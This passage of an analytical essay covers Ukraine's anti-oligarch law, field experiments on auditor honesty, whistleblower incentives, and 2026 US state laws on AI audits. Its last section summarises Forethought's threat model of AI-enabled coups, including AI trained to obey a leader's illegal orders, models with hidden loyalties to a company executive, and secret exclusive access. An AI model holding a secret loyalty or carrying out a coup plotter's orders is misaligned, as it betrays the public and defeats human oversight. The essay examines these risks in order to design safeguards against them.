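- **Wealth.** His confirmed assets, leaving out media, exceed a million times the official subsistence minimum for a working-age adult. *Ukraine’s Anti-Oligarch Law* put this at 2.4 billion hryvnias, or $91 million, in 2021.

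Because any three are enough, the definition covers some people who are not very rich and misses others who are. Four invented people illustrate this:

| Person | Criteria met | Oligarch? | After selling the outlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich party donor with a television channel | Politics, media, wealth | Yes | No |
| Rich party donor with a channel and a power monopoly | All four | Yes | Yes |
| Party donor with a small monopoly and a newspaper | Politics, media, monopoly | Yes | No |
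| Billionaire party donor with neither media nor a monopoly | Politics, wealth | No | – |

The National Security and Defence Council, which the president heads, decides who goes on the register. The cabinet, a council member, the central bank, the security service or the competition authority can propose a name. The council must notify the person at least ten business days before it meets, and he can reply in writing. He can speak at the meeting only if the council agrees, and the council can proceed without him even if he has a good reason to be absent.

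A listed person may not give money to parties or to other people's campaigns, finance political demonstrations or buy large state companies in privatisations. He must also declare his assets as officials do. He can still run for office and pay for his own campaign.

Officials, including judges, must report any conversation with an oligarch or his representative by the next day, whatever they discussed. They need not report court hearings, events broadcast live or official meetings with a published list of participants. This rule could help investigators, because an unreported meeting is much easier to prove than a quid pro quo.

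The law could also weaken the officials who are supposed to watch the rich. Officials must report contact with a listed person, and a missing or late report is a ground for removing the head of the central bank, members of the election commission and the director of the National Anti-Corruption Bureau. A listed person must tell officials about his status before talking to them, but an official who fails to report the contact is responsible even if the listed person didn't disclose his status. A tycoon's representative could therefore telephone an inconvenient investigator without saying whom he works for, and her failure to report the call would give her enemies a pretext to dismiss her.

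### Leaving the register by selling a channel

To leave the register, a person must show that at least two of the four criteria don't apply to him. A rich donor who owns a TV channel but no monopoly can leave by selling the channel. He is then allowed to fund parties and bid for state companies again.

The buyer must be independent of the oligarch and have an "impeccable business reputation". The law rules out buyers with criminal records, recent sanctions or large unpaid taxes, and anyone who pays far below the market price or cannot prove where the money came from. The Justice Ministry checks the buyer and sends its conclusion to the president's council (Richter, 2023, *“Impeccable reputation” regulation for media owners approved*).

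Whether such a sale counts as a success depends on the law's purpose. If the purpose is to separate television from politics and big business, a real sale achieves that, and the seller deserves to leave the register. If he lends the buyer the money or keeps choosing the editor, he is evading the law. The law covers such a loan because it counts financing as a form of control, but officials would have to find the loan. If the channel loses money, the best clue to who controls it may be who pays for its losses after the sale.

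The bigger weakness is that a buyer with a good reputation cannot go on the register if he meets the criteria only because he bought a channel. A channel could therefore pass from one rich party donor to another without either ending up on the register. If the new owner is also a friend of the president, the public may end up worse off, as it did when Hungary's government helped its allies replace a media owner who had turned against it.

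The law is also oddly drafted, because media assets do not count towards the wealth threshold but the cash from selling them apparently does. A party donor with a monopoly, a channel and 2.3 billion hryvnias in other assets might sell the channel for 0.2 billion. He would no longer meet the media criterion, but he would now meet the wealth criterion and so stay on the register.

### Media sales, the war and a register on hold

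The threat of being listed was apparently enough to make some owners give up their media before the council could act. Within days of the signing, Petro Poroshenko, Zelensky's predecessor and main rival, sold his two news channels to a new company whose owners included journalists. In July 2022 Rinat Akhmetov, the country's richest man, said he would give up his broadcasting licences. He blamed the law's deadline for selling, saying he could not get fair terms during a war.

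The main restrictions took effect on 7 May 2022. That July the council's secretary, Oleksiy Danilov, said that 86 people met the criteria but named none of them, according to the Kyiv Independent's *86 people fall under criteria of oligarchs according to new law* (2022). The preliminary figure had been 13. An unpublished list lets a president offer to leave a media owner off it in exchange for friendly coverage. The owner should be willing to provide coverage worth up to as much as he would lose by being listed, and the president loses nothing by leaving him off. Nobody has shown that Zelensky made such an offer, but his justice minister, Denys Maliuska, called the law "a gun that hangs on the wall", according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Law on oligarchs implementation delayed due to lack of Venice Commission's opinion*.

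By then Russia's invasion had weakened the oligarchs far more than the law had. Akhmetov lost half his assets, according to the Kyiv Independent. The Kennan Institute, an American research centre, reports that Russian strikes on industry greatly reduced the value of many tycoons' holdings. The Ukrainian government nationalised their shares in several major companies and stripped some of them of citizenship, reportedly including Kolomoisky.

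In September 2023 the speaker of parliament, Ruslan Stefanchuk, told RFE/RL (2023) that the law had already had a positive effect because "a lot" of oligarchs had sold properties. Sales made before the invasion, such as Poroshenko's, are reasonable evidence of that effect. Later sales are much weaker evidence, because an oligarch whose steelworks had been destroyed in the war had other reasons to stop funding a television channel.

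The owners' retreat did not produce a more independent press. Since February 2022, major channels have carried a joint news broadcast, the "telethon". The Kyiv Independent's *EU says Ukraine must speed up rule of law reforms* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, called on Ukraine for the third year in a row to reconsider it. The war explains the telethon better than the law does. But while the telethon lasts, there are fewer rival broadcasters to report a story the government dislikes.

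### The Venice Commission's objection

In June 2022 the European Commission asked Ukraine to apply the law in a legally sound way and to take account of advice from the Venice Commission, a body of constitutional lawyers that advises the Council of Europe's members. The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Law on the prevention of threats to national security* (2023) accepted that concentrated private influence is dangerous but advised Ukraine not to apply the law as it stood.

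The opinion contrasts a "personal" approach, which identifies individuals and restricts what they may do, with a "systemic" one, which strengthens rules that apply to everyone, such as those on competition, party finance, taxation, public procurement and money laundering. Suppose a man whose channels have 30% of the television audience wants to buy another. Under a personal law, the council considers who he is and whether he gives money to parties. Under a merger rule, the competition authority considers only how large his share would become, and he can challenge its decision in court. Public records of who ultimately owns each company would stop him from buying the channel through a cousin, and a limit on donations would apply to both him and his rivals.

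The Venice Commission found the Ukrainian law punitive and open to political misuse, according to Ukrinform's *Venice Commission notes “punitive” nature of “deoligarchization law”*. It would accept measures against individuals only as a temporary last resort, alongside systemic measures. They would also need clear criteria, an independent body to make the decisions and judges able to review them. The Ukrainian law gives the decisions to a council headed by the president, which is not independent.

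Its main argument, which it calls a paradox, is that a country doesn't need personal measures if its officials and judges are independent enough to apply them fairly, because it can use ordinary law. But if oligarchs have already captured the officials and judges, the measures will either fail or depend on executive orders that no court can properly control.

This argument is strong against the Ukrainian law but proves less than it seems to, because systemic rules also need honest people to enforce them. A captured competition authority can ignore a merger as easily as a captured council can leave a friend off a register. Systemic rules can also be used as weapons, as when Russia's rulers used ordinary tax law to break up Yukos. And few countries' institutions are all honest or all captured. According to European Pravda's *ЕС обнародовал отчет о расширении-2026* (2026), the EU considers Ukraine's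 specialised anti-corruption bodies generally independent and effective but wants faster reform of the judiciary. A country in that position could let its most trustworthy court decide who belongs on a register. That would answer much of the objection about political misuse, though the court would still be restricting people who had committed no offence.

### The government's reply

Maliuska announced the commission's advice on 9 June 2023, four days before the text came out. According to European Pravda's *Venice Commission recommends Ukraine postpone anti-oligarchy law until war is over* (2023), he presented it as a recommendation to wait until the war was over and said Ukraine's oligarchs had been expecting crushing criticism of the law. The commission did recommend postponement, partly because the war had reduced the oligarchs' influence, but Maliuska left out its objections to the law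 itself.

The Kennan Institute reports that officials first reacted to the opinion "with some contempt". They had a fair complaint, because the EU had made action against oligarchs a condition of progress towards membership, and Maliuska said the EU had even told Georgia to study Ukraine's example. By September the government had changed its plans in line with the opinion. Stefanchuk conceded that the law was imperfect and said Ukraine had agreed to defer it, but he expected it to work once in force.

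A redraft published by the Centre of Policy and Legal Reform, a Ukrainian think tank, would abolish the register and the contact reports, on the ground that being an oligarch is not an offence. It would define an oligarch as someone who is involved in politics, has a fortune above about €350 million (five times the current threshold), and has either media influence or a monopoly. Lawful donations would no longer count as political involvement. In place of the register and reports, the anti-corruption agency would check bills for hidden favours to monopolists and media owners.

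### Georgia and Moldova

Georgia copied the Ukrainian model, and the danger was obvious because Bidzina Ivanishvili, the country's richest man, had created the ruling party, Georgian Dream. According to InterPressNews' *Venice Commission*, the commission warned that the law could be used arbitrarily, because of public statements that it would apply to the opposition. Georgia's revised draft let an Anti-Corruption Bureau, instead of a president's council, decide who counted as an oligarch, which helps only if the bureau is independent of the ruling party. Parliament approved the draft at second reading on 13 June 2023, days after the commission had advised against it.

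Moldova also drafted a law targeting individual oligarchs, but in May 2023 it adopted an action plan that relied more on general rules. The plan would lower the limit on an owner's share of the audiovisual market from 35% to 25% (Richter 2023, in *Venice Commission*). An owner with 30% would have to reduce that share, regardless of which party he supported.

In November 2026 the European Commission listed Moldova and Ukraine among the four candidates making the most progress, and Georgia among those stalled or going backwards. Their oligarch laws had little effect on these placements, because the assessment covers everything from farming to foreign policy.

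Ukraine has put off the personal approach without completing the systemic one. The EU's 2026 report found limited progress on the rule of law and no new laws that significantly advanced the fight against corruption. It criticised Ukraine's resistance to letting international experts help choose judges and called for a more open way of appointing the prosecutor general, whom the president selects and parliament confirms. The last prosecutor general, Ruslan Kravchenko, lost his post amid a corruption investigation and fled to Austria. The oligarch law is due to expire in November 2031, ten years after it came into force, so delaying it until then would have the same effect as repealing it.

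### Should the law limit fortunes instead?

The register would not have reduced anyone's fortune. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns argues in *Limitarianism* (2024) that nobody should own more than about 10 million dollars or euros, roughly a ninth of the threshold in Ukraine's law. One of her reasons is that the rich can turn money into political power in too many ways to block separately. They can fund candidates, buy media or threaten to move their investments abroad, and a limit on donations restricts only the first.

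In *Oligarchy* (2011), the political scientist Jeffrey Winters argues that the very rich use their wealth above all to defend it, by hiring gunmen where the state is weak and lawyers and lobbyists where it is strong, and that elections do not end this. On his account, if a country drives out particular oligarchs but leaves wealth as concentrated as before, others will soon replace them.

A limit on everyone's wealth would at least prevent a president from choosing whom to label an oligarch. But parliament would have to pass it over the objections of people who can pay legislators to vote against it, and the tax office would have to value every large fortune honestly. The Venice Commission's dilemma applies here too, because a state able to do all this fairly may already be able to stop the rich from buying its officials.

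Breaking up companies is a more modest remedy. If one person owns all three main channels, a president can silence them by satisfying that owner. If a competition authority splits them among three independent owners, the president has to pay all three, which may cost more than their silence is worth to him. But if the new owners all depend on the government for advertising or licences, the split may only give the government weaker partners who are easier to replace.

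The main argument against limiting fortunes is that rulers also need restraining, and rich people can afford to do it. Milton Friedman argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that a dissident in a market economy needs to persuade only a few wealthy backers, whereas under socialism he would have to persuade the state to fund its own critics. Ukraine before the war offers some support for this, because rival tycoons owned different channels and a story suppressed on one could appear on another. Kira Rudyk, leader of the opposition Voice party, feared that the oligarch law would let the president decide who could control the media. Another opposition member, Oleksiy Goncharenko, compared the law to the methods Vladimir Putin had used to increase his power.

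Yet a large fortune makes its owner independent only if the ruler cannot easily take it away. A mine owner who needs government permits has more to fear from a president than a newspaper family that earns its income from readers, even if the mine owner is a hundred times richer. In Peru, Montesinos bribed the indebted owners of the big television channels but failed to bribe the family that owned a financially sound newspaper.

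Robeyns could also reply that many moderately rich people can together do what one billionaire does. An investigative newsroom that costs $5 million a year could be funded by one billionaire or by a thousand people each giving $5,000 a year. A president might stop the billionaire's funding by cancelling one licence, but he would have to frighten hundreds of the smaller donors to do the same damage. However, the smaller donors may take longer than the billionaire to commit the money, because each may wait for the others to give first.

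## Auditors and informers: field experiments and the new AI audit laws

An auditor, like a newspaper, can lose its independence to whoever pays it. In most industries, the firm being audited chooses the auditor, pays it and decides whether to rehire it. An auditor may therefore lose a client by reporting bad news and gain others by being known as lenient. The hope of another contract can have the same effect as a bribe, but it is legal. In 2000, the year before it collapsed, the energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $25 million to audit its books and another $27 million for other work.

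### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered the dirtier factories to submit a pollution audit every year. Each factory hired its own auditor. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. But a factory could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200–300), when a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000. At that price, auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

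Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test another system. Their sample was all 473 factories in two regions that had to submit audits. They randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
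3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within two weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of factories broke the limit for dust and soot from their boilers. According to the colleges' measurements, 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed a factory meeting the standard. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80%.

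Factories under the new rules also polluted less, with emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower about six months after the last audits. If readings followed a normal distribution, that would move a factory from the 50th percentile of emissions to about the 42nd. The dirtiest factories reduced emissions the most, probably because the regulator punished them most severely. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories.

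Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from hiring more honest people. But Duflo and colleagues cannot tell which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the treatment group got all of them. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Without repeat checks, a better-paid auditor could still take bribes, and if factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. The new rules did not end cheating. Auditors still reported 39% of dust readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

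### Auditing officials in Indonesia and Brazil

In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Benjamin Olken tested audits of public officials in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Government auditors normally inspected about 4% of such projects, but Olken arranged for some villages to learn in advance that an audit was certain. To measure theft, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads, estimated what the materials and labour should have cost, and compared the result with the villages' accounts.

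The certainty of an audit reduced missing spending by about 8 percentage points, from roughly 28% to 20%. Inviting villagers to meetings where they could question the officials had little effect on average. But officials in audited villages also gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives, which is easier to defend to an auditor than missing gravel.

Since 2003, Brazil has used a public lottery to choose towns where federal auditors examine how the local government spent federal money. Some towns were drawn more than once, so Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan could compare towns audited for the first time with towns audited before. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018), they estimate that an earlier audit reduced later corruption by 8% and raised the chance of legal action by about 20%. They attribute most of the reduction in corruption to politicians' fear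 of penalties other than losing an election, such as prosecution.

Brazil's 8% reduction is much smaller than Indonesia's reduction of 8 percentage points, which was more than a quarter of the missing money. The studies also measured different things, because the Indonesian officials knew that an audit was coming, whereas Brazil's mayors had already been through one and faced only a small chance of another.

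All three systems had a higher authority that wanted the truth. A court had ordered the audits in Gujarat, and national auditors inspected local officials in Indonesia and Brazil. A national leader who is colluding with a rich partner has no such authority above him. He can cut the audit office's budget, appoint a friend to run it or suppress its reports. He may still want accurate audits of mayors from other parties, so a working audit system does not prove that anyone is monitoring the leader.

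A public lottery helps somewhat even then, because a leader cannot quietly remove an ally's town from a draw that journalists are watching. But he can influence what the auditors write and whether prosecutors act on it. Auditors of a national government therefore need protections like those of South Africa's Public Protector, whom the president could not dismiss.

### Making partners distrust each other

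The partners in a bargain already have the evidence that an auditor has to find. Competition authorities obtain this evidence by offering leniency, so that the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess escapes punishment and the others do not. In 1993 the US Justice Department made leniency automatic for companies that confess before an investigation begins.

An invented example shows how this works. Two partners each value the future of their bargain at 40, and each would face a penalty of 100 if prosecutors proved it. If both stay silent, prosecutors have a 10% chance of finding out, so each expects to lose 0.1 × (100 + 40) = 14. A partner who stays silent while the other confesses loses the full 140. One who confesses first loses only the 40, because he escapes the penalty. If r is the chance that the other will confess, a partner does better by confessing first when

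14(1 − r) + 140r > 40,

which means when r is above about 21%. Neither partner has to want to confess, because it is enough for each to suspect that the other might. Without leniency, confessing would cost 140 and neither would do it.

A reward strengthens the effect. If the informer also receives 30, confessing costs him only 10, less than the 14 he expects to lose by staying silent, so he should confess even if he trusts his partner completely.

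Rewards also make outsiders more expensive to silence. In the first section's example, each check gave up 20 by selling out, so the partners had to pay 40 for its silence. If an honest report would also bring an expected reward of 10, they would have to pay 60. Silencing two independent checks would then cost 120, more than the bargain's value of 100.

In *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (2012), Maria Bigoni and colleagues compared leniency and rewards in a laboratory market. Leniency discouraged participants from forming cartels but made the cartels that formed more stable. When informers also received rewards, participants reported cartels systematically and prices fell.

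Evidence from real companies is similar. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of the health-care frauds in their sample and 14% of the frauds in other industries. American law gives people who report fraud against the government a share of the money recovered, usually 15% to 30%, and health-care companies do a lot of business with the government. The industries differ in other ways too, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

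Rewards can tempt people to invent accusations, or to let a fraud grow so that their payout will be larger. Courts can limit false accusations by demanding documents and punishing false testimony. Delayed reporting is harder to prevent, though anyone who waits risks a colleague reporting first.

These methods fail if the political partner controls the prosecutors. In Peru, some of Montesinos's subordinates testified against him in exchange for shorter sentences, but only after he had fallen from power. A president with the power to pardon can also reverse the incentive by promising to pardon anyone who stays silent. In the example, a reliable promise would remove the penalty of 100, leaving the partner almost nothing to gain by confessing. Leniency therefore works best when it comes from someone the leader cannot overrule, such as a state prosecutor or a foreign government.

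### Punishing only the person who takes the bribe

In 2011 Kaushik Basu, then chief economic adviser to India's government, proposed making it legal to pay "harassment bribes", which officials demand for something a person already has a right to, such as a tax refund. If the law punishes both sides, both have an interest in hiding the bribe once it has been paid. Basu would give payers immunity and their money back if a court convicted the official, and would increase the official's punishment. Payers would then have a reason to report the bribe, and an official who expected them to do so would be less likely to ask for one.

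The economist Jean Drèze objected that legal immunity might make people less reluctant to pay bribes. A citizen may also decide that 100 is not worth several days in court.

Klaus Abbink and colleagues tested the proposal in *Letting the Briber Go Free* (2014), using a laboratory game where officials could demand harassment bribes and citizens could report them. Immunity for the payer could substantially reduce bribery, but the effect was weaker when citizens had little to gain financially from reporting or when officials could retaliate. Retaliation is easy outside the laboratory, since a shopkeeper who reports an inspector this year may need his signature next year. It can also be deadly. In 2021 gunmen killed Babita Deokaran, a South African health official who had reported suspicious payments.

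India's parliament adopted a limited version of Basu's idea in 2018. If an official forces someone to pay a bribe, the payer escapes punishment by reporting it within seven days.

Basu did not intend his proposal for deals that benefit both sides. A tycoon who has paid a bribe for an oil licence worth billions would not give up the licence to get the bribe back. Punishing only the official might suit the case of the Russian businessmen who felt obliged to help renovate a palace, since they were closer to victims. But they would have had to report the Kremlin to prosecutors who answered to it.

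### Who controls an AI company's auditor

Illinois and California passed laws on AI audits in 2026. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits of the largest developers, while California's SB 813 and AB 1405 set rules for the auditors. In the White House accord that September, six companies promised to work with outside auditors. That month, Anthropic and OpenAI also pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

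| Arrangement | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who sees the report | Who can remove the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | Developer; the state and the public get a redacted copy | Developer can choose another the next year |
| California SB 813 | Client, if it wants an auditor the state has designated | Client may pay | Client; the state gets a report on methods | State can end the designation; client can stop hiring |
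| California AB 1405 | Client, from a state register | Client may pay | Client | State can strike the auditor off; client can stop hiring |
| White House accord | Company | Presumably the company | A committee of the company's board | Presumably the company |
| Embedded evaluators | Company, unless it gives up the choice | Depends on the company's terms | Depends on the company's terms | Company, unless it gives up the power |

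In all five, the company can keep most of the control that Gujarat's factories lost in the experiment.

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 in July, after it passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The audit requirement covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028, these companies must hire an independent auditor every year, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor's fee cannot depend on the findings, but the company can replace a strict auditor the following year.

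The auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements for a safety framework. Because the developer writes the framework itself, an auditor may have to approve a company that follows a framework requiring little of it. State officials receive only a redacted report, but the developer must keep the full version while the model is in use and for five more years, so it will still exist if investigators ask for it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The $3 million penalty is 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company the audit rule covers, and a far smaller share for the leading ones.

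The law's main strength against a colluding president is that he does not control the people who enforce it, since Illinois voters elect their own attorney general. Developers may follow federal audit rules instead, but only if those rules require independent audits and the state's agency finds them at least equivalent to the state's own. The White House accord would be unlikely to qualify, because it is voluntary.

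AI audits are voluntary under California's SB 813. By 2028 a state agency must set criteria for designating expert auditors and procedures for revoking the designation of those who have conflicts of interest or issue misleading reports, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The auditors must report to the agency and the legislature each year on their methods and any changes in their funding, but they don't have to tell either what they found at a particular company. A court may consider an audit as evidence when someone sues over harm from an AI system, which gives developers some reason to buy one.

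AB 1405 requires anyone who sells audits of compliance with California's AI laws to register from 2029. One especially useful rule in its text (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) requires the auditor to list any evidence or systems it could not access. But the audit report goes to the client, and the law does not require the auditor or the client to publish it.

The rule on auditors taking jobs with clients is weak. An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law only bars the individuals doing the audit from seeking or accepting such a job while they are working on it, so a company could lawfully reward a helpful auditor with a job the month after the audit ends.

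**The accord.** The outside auditor reports to an independent committee of the company's own board, according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The committee could still be useful, since directors who receive a written warning cannot later claim ignorance. But Nvidia's reversal over Jensen Huang after Trump intervened is a reason to doubt that directors would resist pressure from the president.

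**Embedded evaluators.** Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded outside evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. An evaluator inside the company may see training as it happens, whereas a visiting auditor usually depends on documents the company has selected. Embedding evaluators should therefore make hidden problems much easier to detect.

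It also makes the evaluator more dependent on the company, which can withdraw his access to the building and the models. He may come to like the staff, or hope to join them. The pledge would be much stronger if someone else chose and paid the evaluator, and if he could report to a regulator without the company's permission. A company that wanted to end his access would then have to explain why to the regulator.

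### Private expertise and the fear of capture

Developers and their allies have good arguments for private auditors. Few officials can test the most advanced models, and governments struggle to match the salaries of people who can. Tests also become outdated within months, faster than most legislatures can rewrite a law. A private auditor can specialise and work for clients in several states. It can also sign a contract that protects trade secrets, whereas a government office may have to publish its documents.

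ChatAI's *Illinois Could Become First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill. OpenAI said it set clear expectations about safety and accountability, and Anthropic said it formalised several measures that leading companies already took voluntarily. Companies can easily support a law that requires what they already do. Such a law may still be valuable, because companies could not later drop those measures without breaking it.

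Businesses disagreed about AB 1405. According to Citizen Portal's summary of a hearing, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature because AI auditing lacked objective standards. It argued that a registry without such standards would lead to audits of uneven quality. The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, compared AI audits to the audited accounts that businesses already depend on. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because Enron's accounts were audited too.

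Critics worry that the industry will capture the auditors. Credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay, are a warning, because the companies they rate usually pay them. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of ratings that two agencies gave the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

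The history of SB 813 gives the critics some support. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a 2025 version would have let private organisations certify developers under plans that the attorney general could not modify. Applicants would also have audited their own independence from the industry. A later version would have created a state commission to write safety standards, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law dropped both the private certificates and the commission. It gives a state agency more control over who counts as an expert, but does not require companies to use those experts.

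The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, argues that California had to act because the federal government was unable or unwilling to. His office calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework". A voluntary system can help a new profession develop before a state makes audits compulsory, but companies with something to hide have the most reason to stay out.

### Could Gujarat's rules work for AI?

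A state could borrow most of Gujarat's design without creating a large inspectorate. Illinois already charges developers a share of its agency's administrative costs. The legislature could extend the fee to cover the audits, and the agency could assign the auditors at random. A second team could repeat some of the tests without warning. Companies would still pay the full cost, but none could choose its auditor or withhold the auditor's pay.

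This would be harder than in Gujarat because there are so few large developers. An audit team in Gujarat could inspect up to 15 factories a year, so a fully booked team that lost one client would lose about 7% of its work, while an AI auditor with three clients would lose a third. The AI auditor would need a guaranteed income from the pool to risk offending one of them. Random assignment would also give little protection if only three firms were qualified, because a developer could build ties with all three before the draw.

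Accuracy is also harder to measure. Two laboratories that test the same chimney should get similar results, but two expert teams may honestly disagree about whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Paying auditors for agreement might encourage them to repeat the usual opinion. It would be safer to repeat only the tests with a definite result, such as checking whether a safeguard blocks a given set of requests, and to publish both teams' reasoning on the rest. Tests for secret loyalties, which a later section discusses, would be harder still.

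A president could threaten a private auditor too, for instance by cancelling its federal contracts. Auditors in several states would be safer than one national auditor if they did not all depend on the same federal money.

### Legal protection for AI company employees

Employees may learn about a hidden danger long before an auditor does, but they often have a lot to lose by reporting it. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to agree never to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. A threat like this can keep people quiet without the company paying them anything more. Altman apologised, and OpenAI dropped the condition.

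California's SB 53, an early response, requires major AI companies to disclose their safety protocols and protect whistleblowers (Nolan, *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*, 2025). SB 315 in Illinois bars developers from retaliating against employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. It also bans contracts that prevent such reports. Employees can call the attorney general's hotline, and the largest developers must run an anonymous internal reporting system. These developers must send each person who uses the system a monthly update and tell directors and officers about the reports every quarter, excluding any director or officer whom a report implicates. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists these internal reporting duties among the law's distinctive features.

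The Illinois act's main protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, which probably excludes an accountant who notices a strange payment to a politician's relative. The act also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The risk must threaten more than 50 people with death or serious injury, or more than $1 billion in damage, and must involve weapons, unsupervised crimes by an AI system or loss of control over it. If an engineer reported that her company had secretly agreed to make its chatbot favour the president, those protections would not cover her unless the agreement also violated the act, though other whistleblower laws might help her.

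AB 1405 protects employees of audit firms who report misconduct. If a firm softens its findings to please a client, a junior employee can tell the state, and the firm may not punish her for it.

None of this fully compensates an employee for speaking. Suppose she owns shares worth $2 million, and a true report would reduce their value by a quarter. She would lose $500,000 even if the company obeyed every rule against retaliation. A reward paid out of the penalty could offset this, but 30% of Illinois's maximum fine for a first violation is only $300,000. To cover such a loss, legislators would have to raise the penalties or finance the rewards in some other way.

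## A leader and an AI company acting together: the danger and the proposed safeguards

Whistleblower laws protect people who know a secret, so they are of little use if a leader can act without involving those people. A ruler today needs soldiers, officials and analysts to run a surveillance programme or clear a public square, and any of them may refuse an order or describe it to a journalist. If AI systems did their work, he could manage without most of them. A frontier AI company, meaning one that develops the most capable AI systems of its time, could then sell him a way to act without their cooperation, which no banker or broadcaster could ever offer.

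### Fewer accomplices, fewer leaks

Suppose, as in the first section's secrecy example, that each accomplice independently has a 1% chance of exposing a plot. A plot with 100 accomplices then stays secret with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and a plot with five stays secret with probability 0.99⁵, or about 95%. A ruler who replaces 95 of his 100 accomplices with machines therefore cuts the risk of exposure from about 63% to about 5%, even if the other five are no more loyal than before.

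People can also stop a plot by refusing to take part. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent troops into Moscow. An elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

An AI system could also refuse or raise the alarm, but copies of one system tend to make the same choice. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the system would report the plot, in which case all 95 copies would report it, and otherwise none would. The plot then stays secret about 94% of the time (0.95 × 0.99), as if the 95 copies were a single extra accomplice. The similarity between copies could also protect the public. If developers train a system to refuse reliably, a ruler can't find a more willing copy, as he might find a more willing colonel. A lot therefore depends on who decides how the company trains its systems.

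### Forethought's three dangers

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research organisation Forethought in April 2025. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, planning, persuasion and hacking. No such system existed then, but they noted that many researchers thought one could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

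One danger is AI that is openly loyal to a leader. In one hypothetical scenario, a military hurriedly replaces soldiers with robots because it fears a rival power. The head of state points out that he is commander-in-chief and insists that the robots obey him. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but never specify which takes priority, so in some situations the robots will carry out his illegal orders.

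An AI system could also have a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group against its stated purpose. The authors compare such a system to a human spy and think it would most likely serve an executive of the company that built it. It could also pass its loyalty on to later systems if the company used it to develop them. In 2025 they judged that it would be very difficult to give a prominent system a secret loyalty without anyone noticing, but they expect this to become easier as AI takes over the work of the researchers who might notice.

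The third danger is exclusive access. AI companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. If those models could plan campaigns or break into computers far better than anyone else's, a few executives or officials might have a secret advantage. They might not need to control a whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

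Forethought calls the risk "alarmingly high" but doesn't put a number on it. The case rests on reasoning and invented scenarios, because nobody has yet carried out a coup this way. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but very few in mature democracies, where soldiers generally stay loyal to the institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. This history is only a partial guide, because automation could remove the protection that soldiers' loyalty provides.

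### What each partner could supply

Most of Forethought's scenarios have a single plotter, but a head of state and a company chief might each find a coup easier with the other's help.

| | Head of state | Chief of a frontier AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Has | Command of the armed forces, public contracts, secrecy rules, pardons | The most capable AI systems and the means to train new ones |
| Lacks | The skill to build or inspect AI | Legal authority, troops and a place inside state systems |
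| Could ask the other for | AI that puts his orders above the law, and early access to the best planning tools | A contract as sole supplier, freedom from inspection and protection from prosecution |

No public evidence shows that anyone has made such a bargain. The recent dealings between AI firms and the White House concerned licences, investments and donations.

The partners would also have good reason to distrust each other. The president could not easily tell whether the AI systems he received were loyal to him or secretly loyal to the company chief. The company chief would worry that the president, once he had working AI, would no longer need him, much as Putin no longer needed the bankers. This distrust might prevent a bargain or push them to share control.

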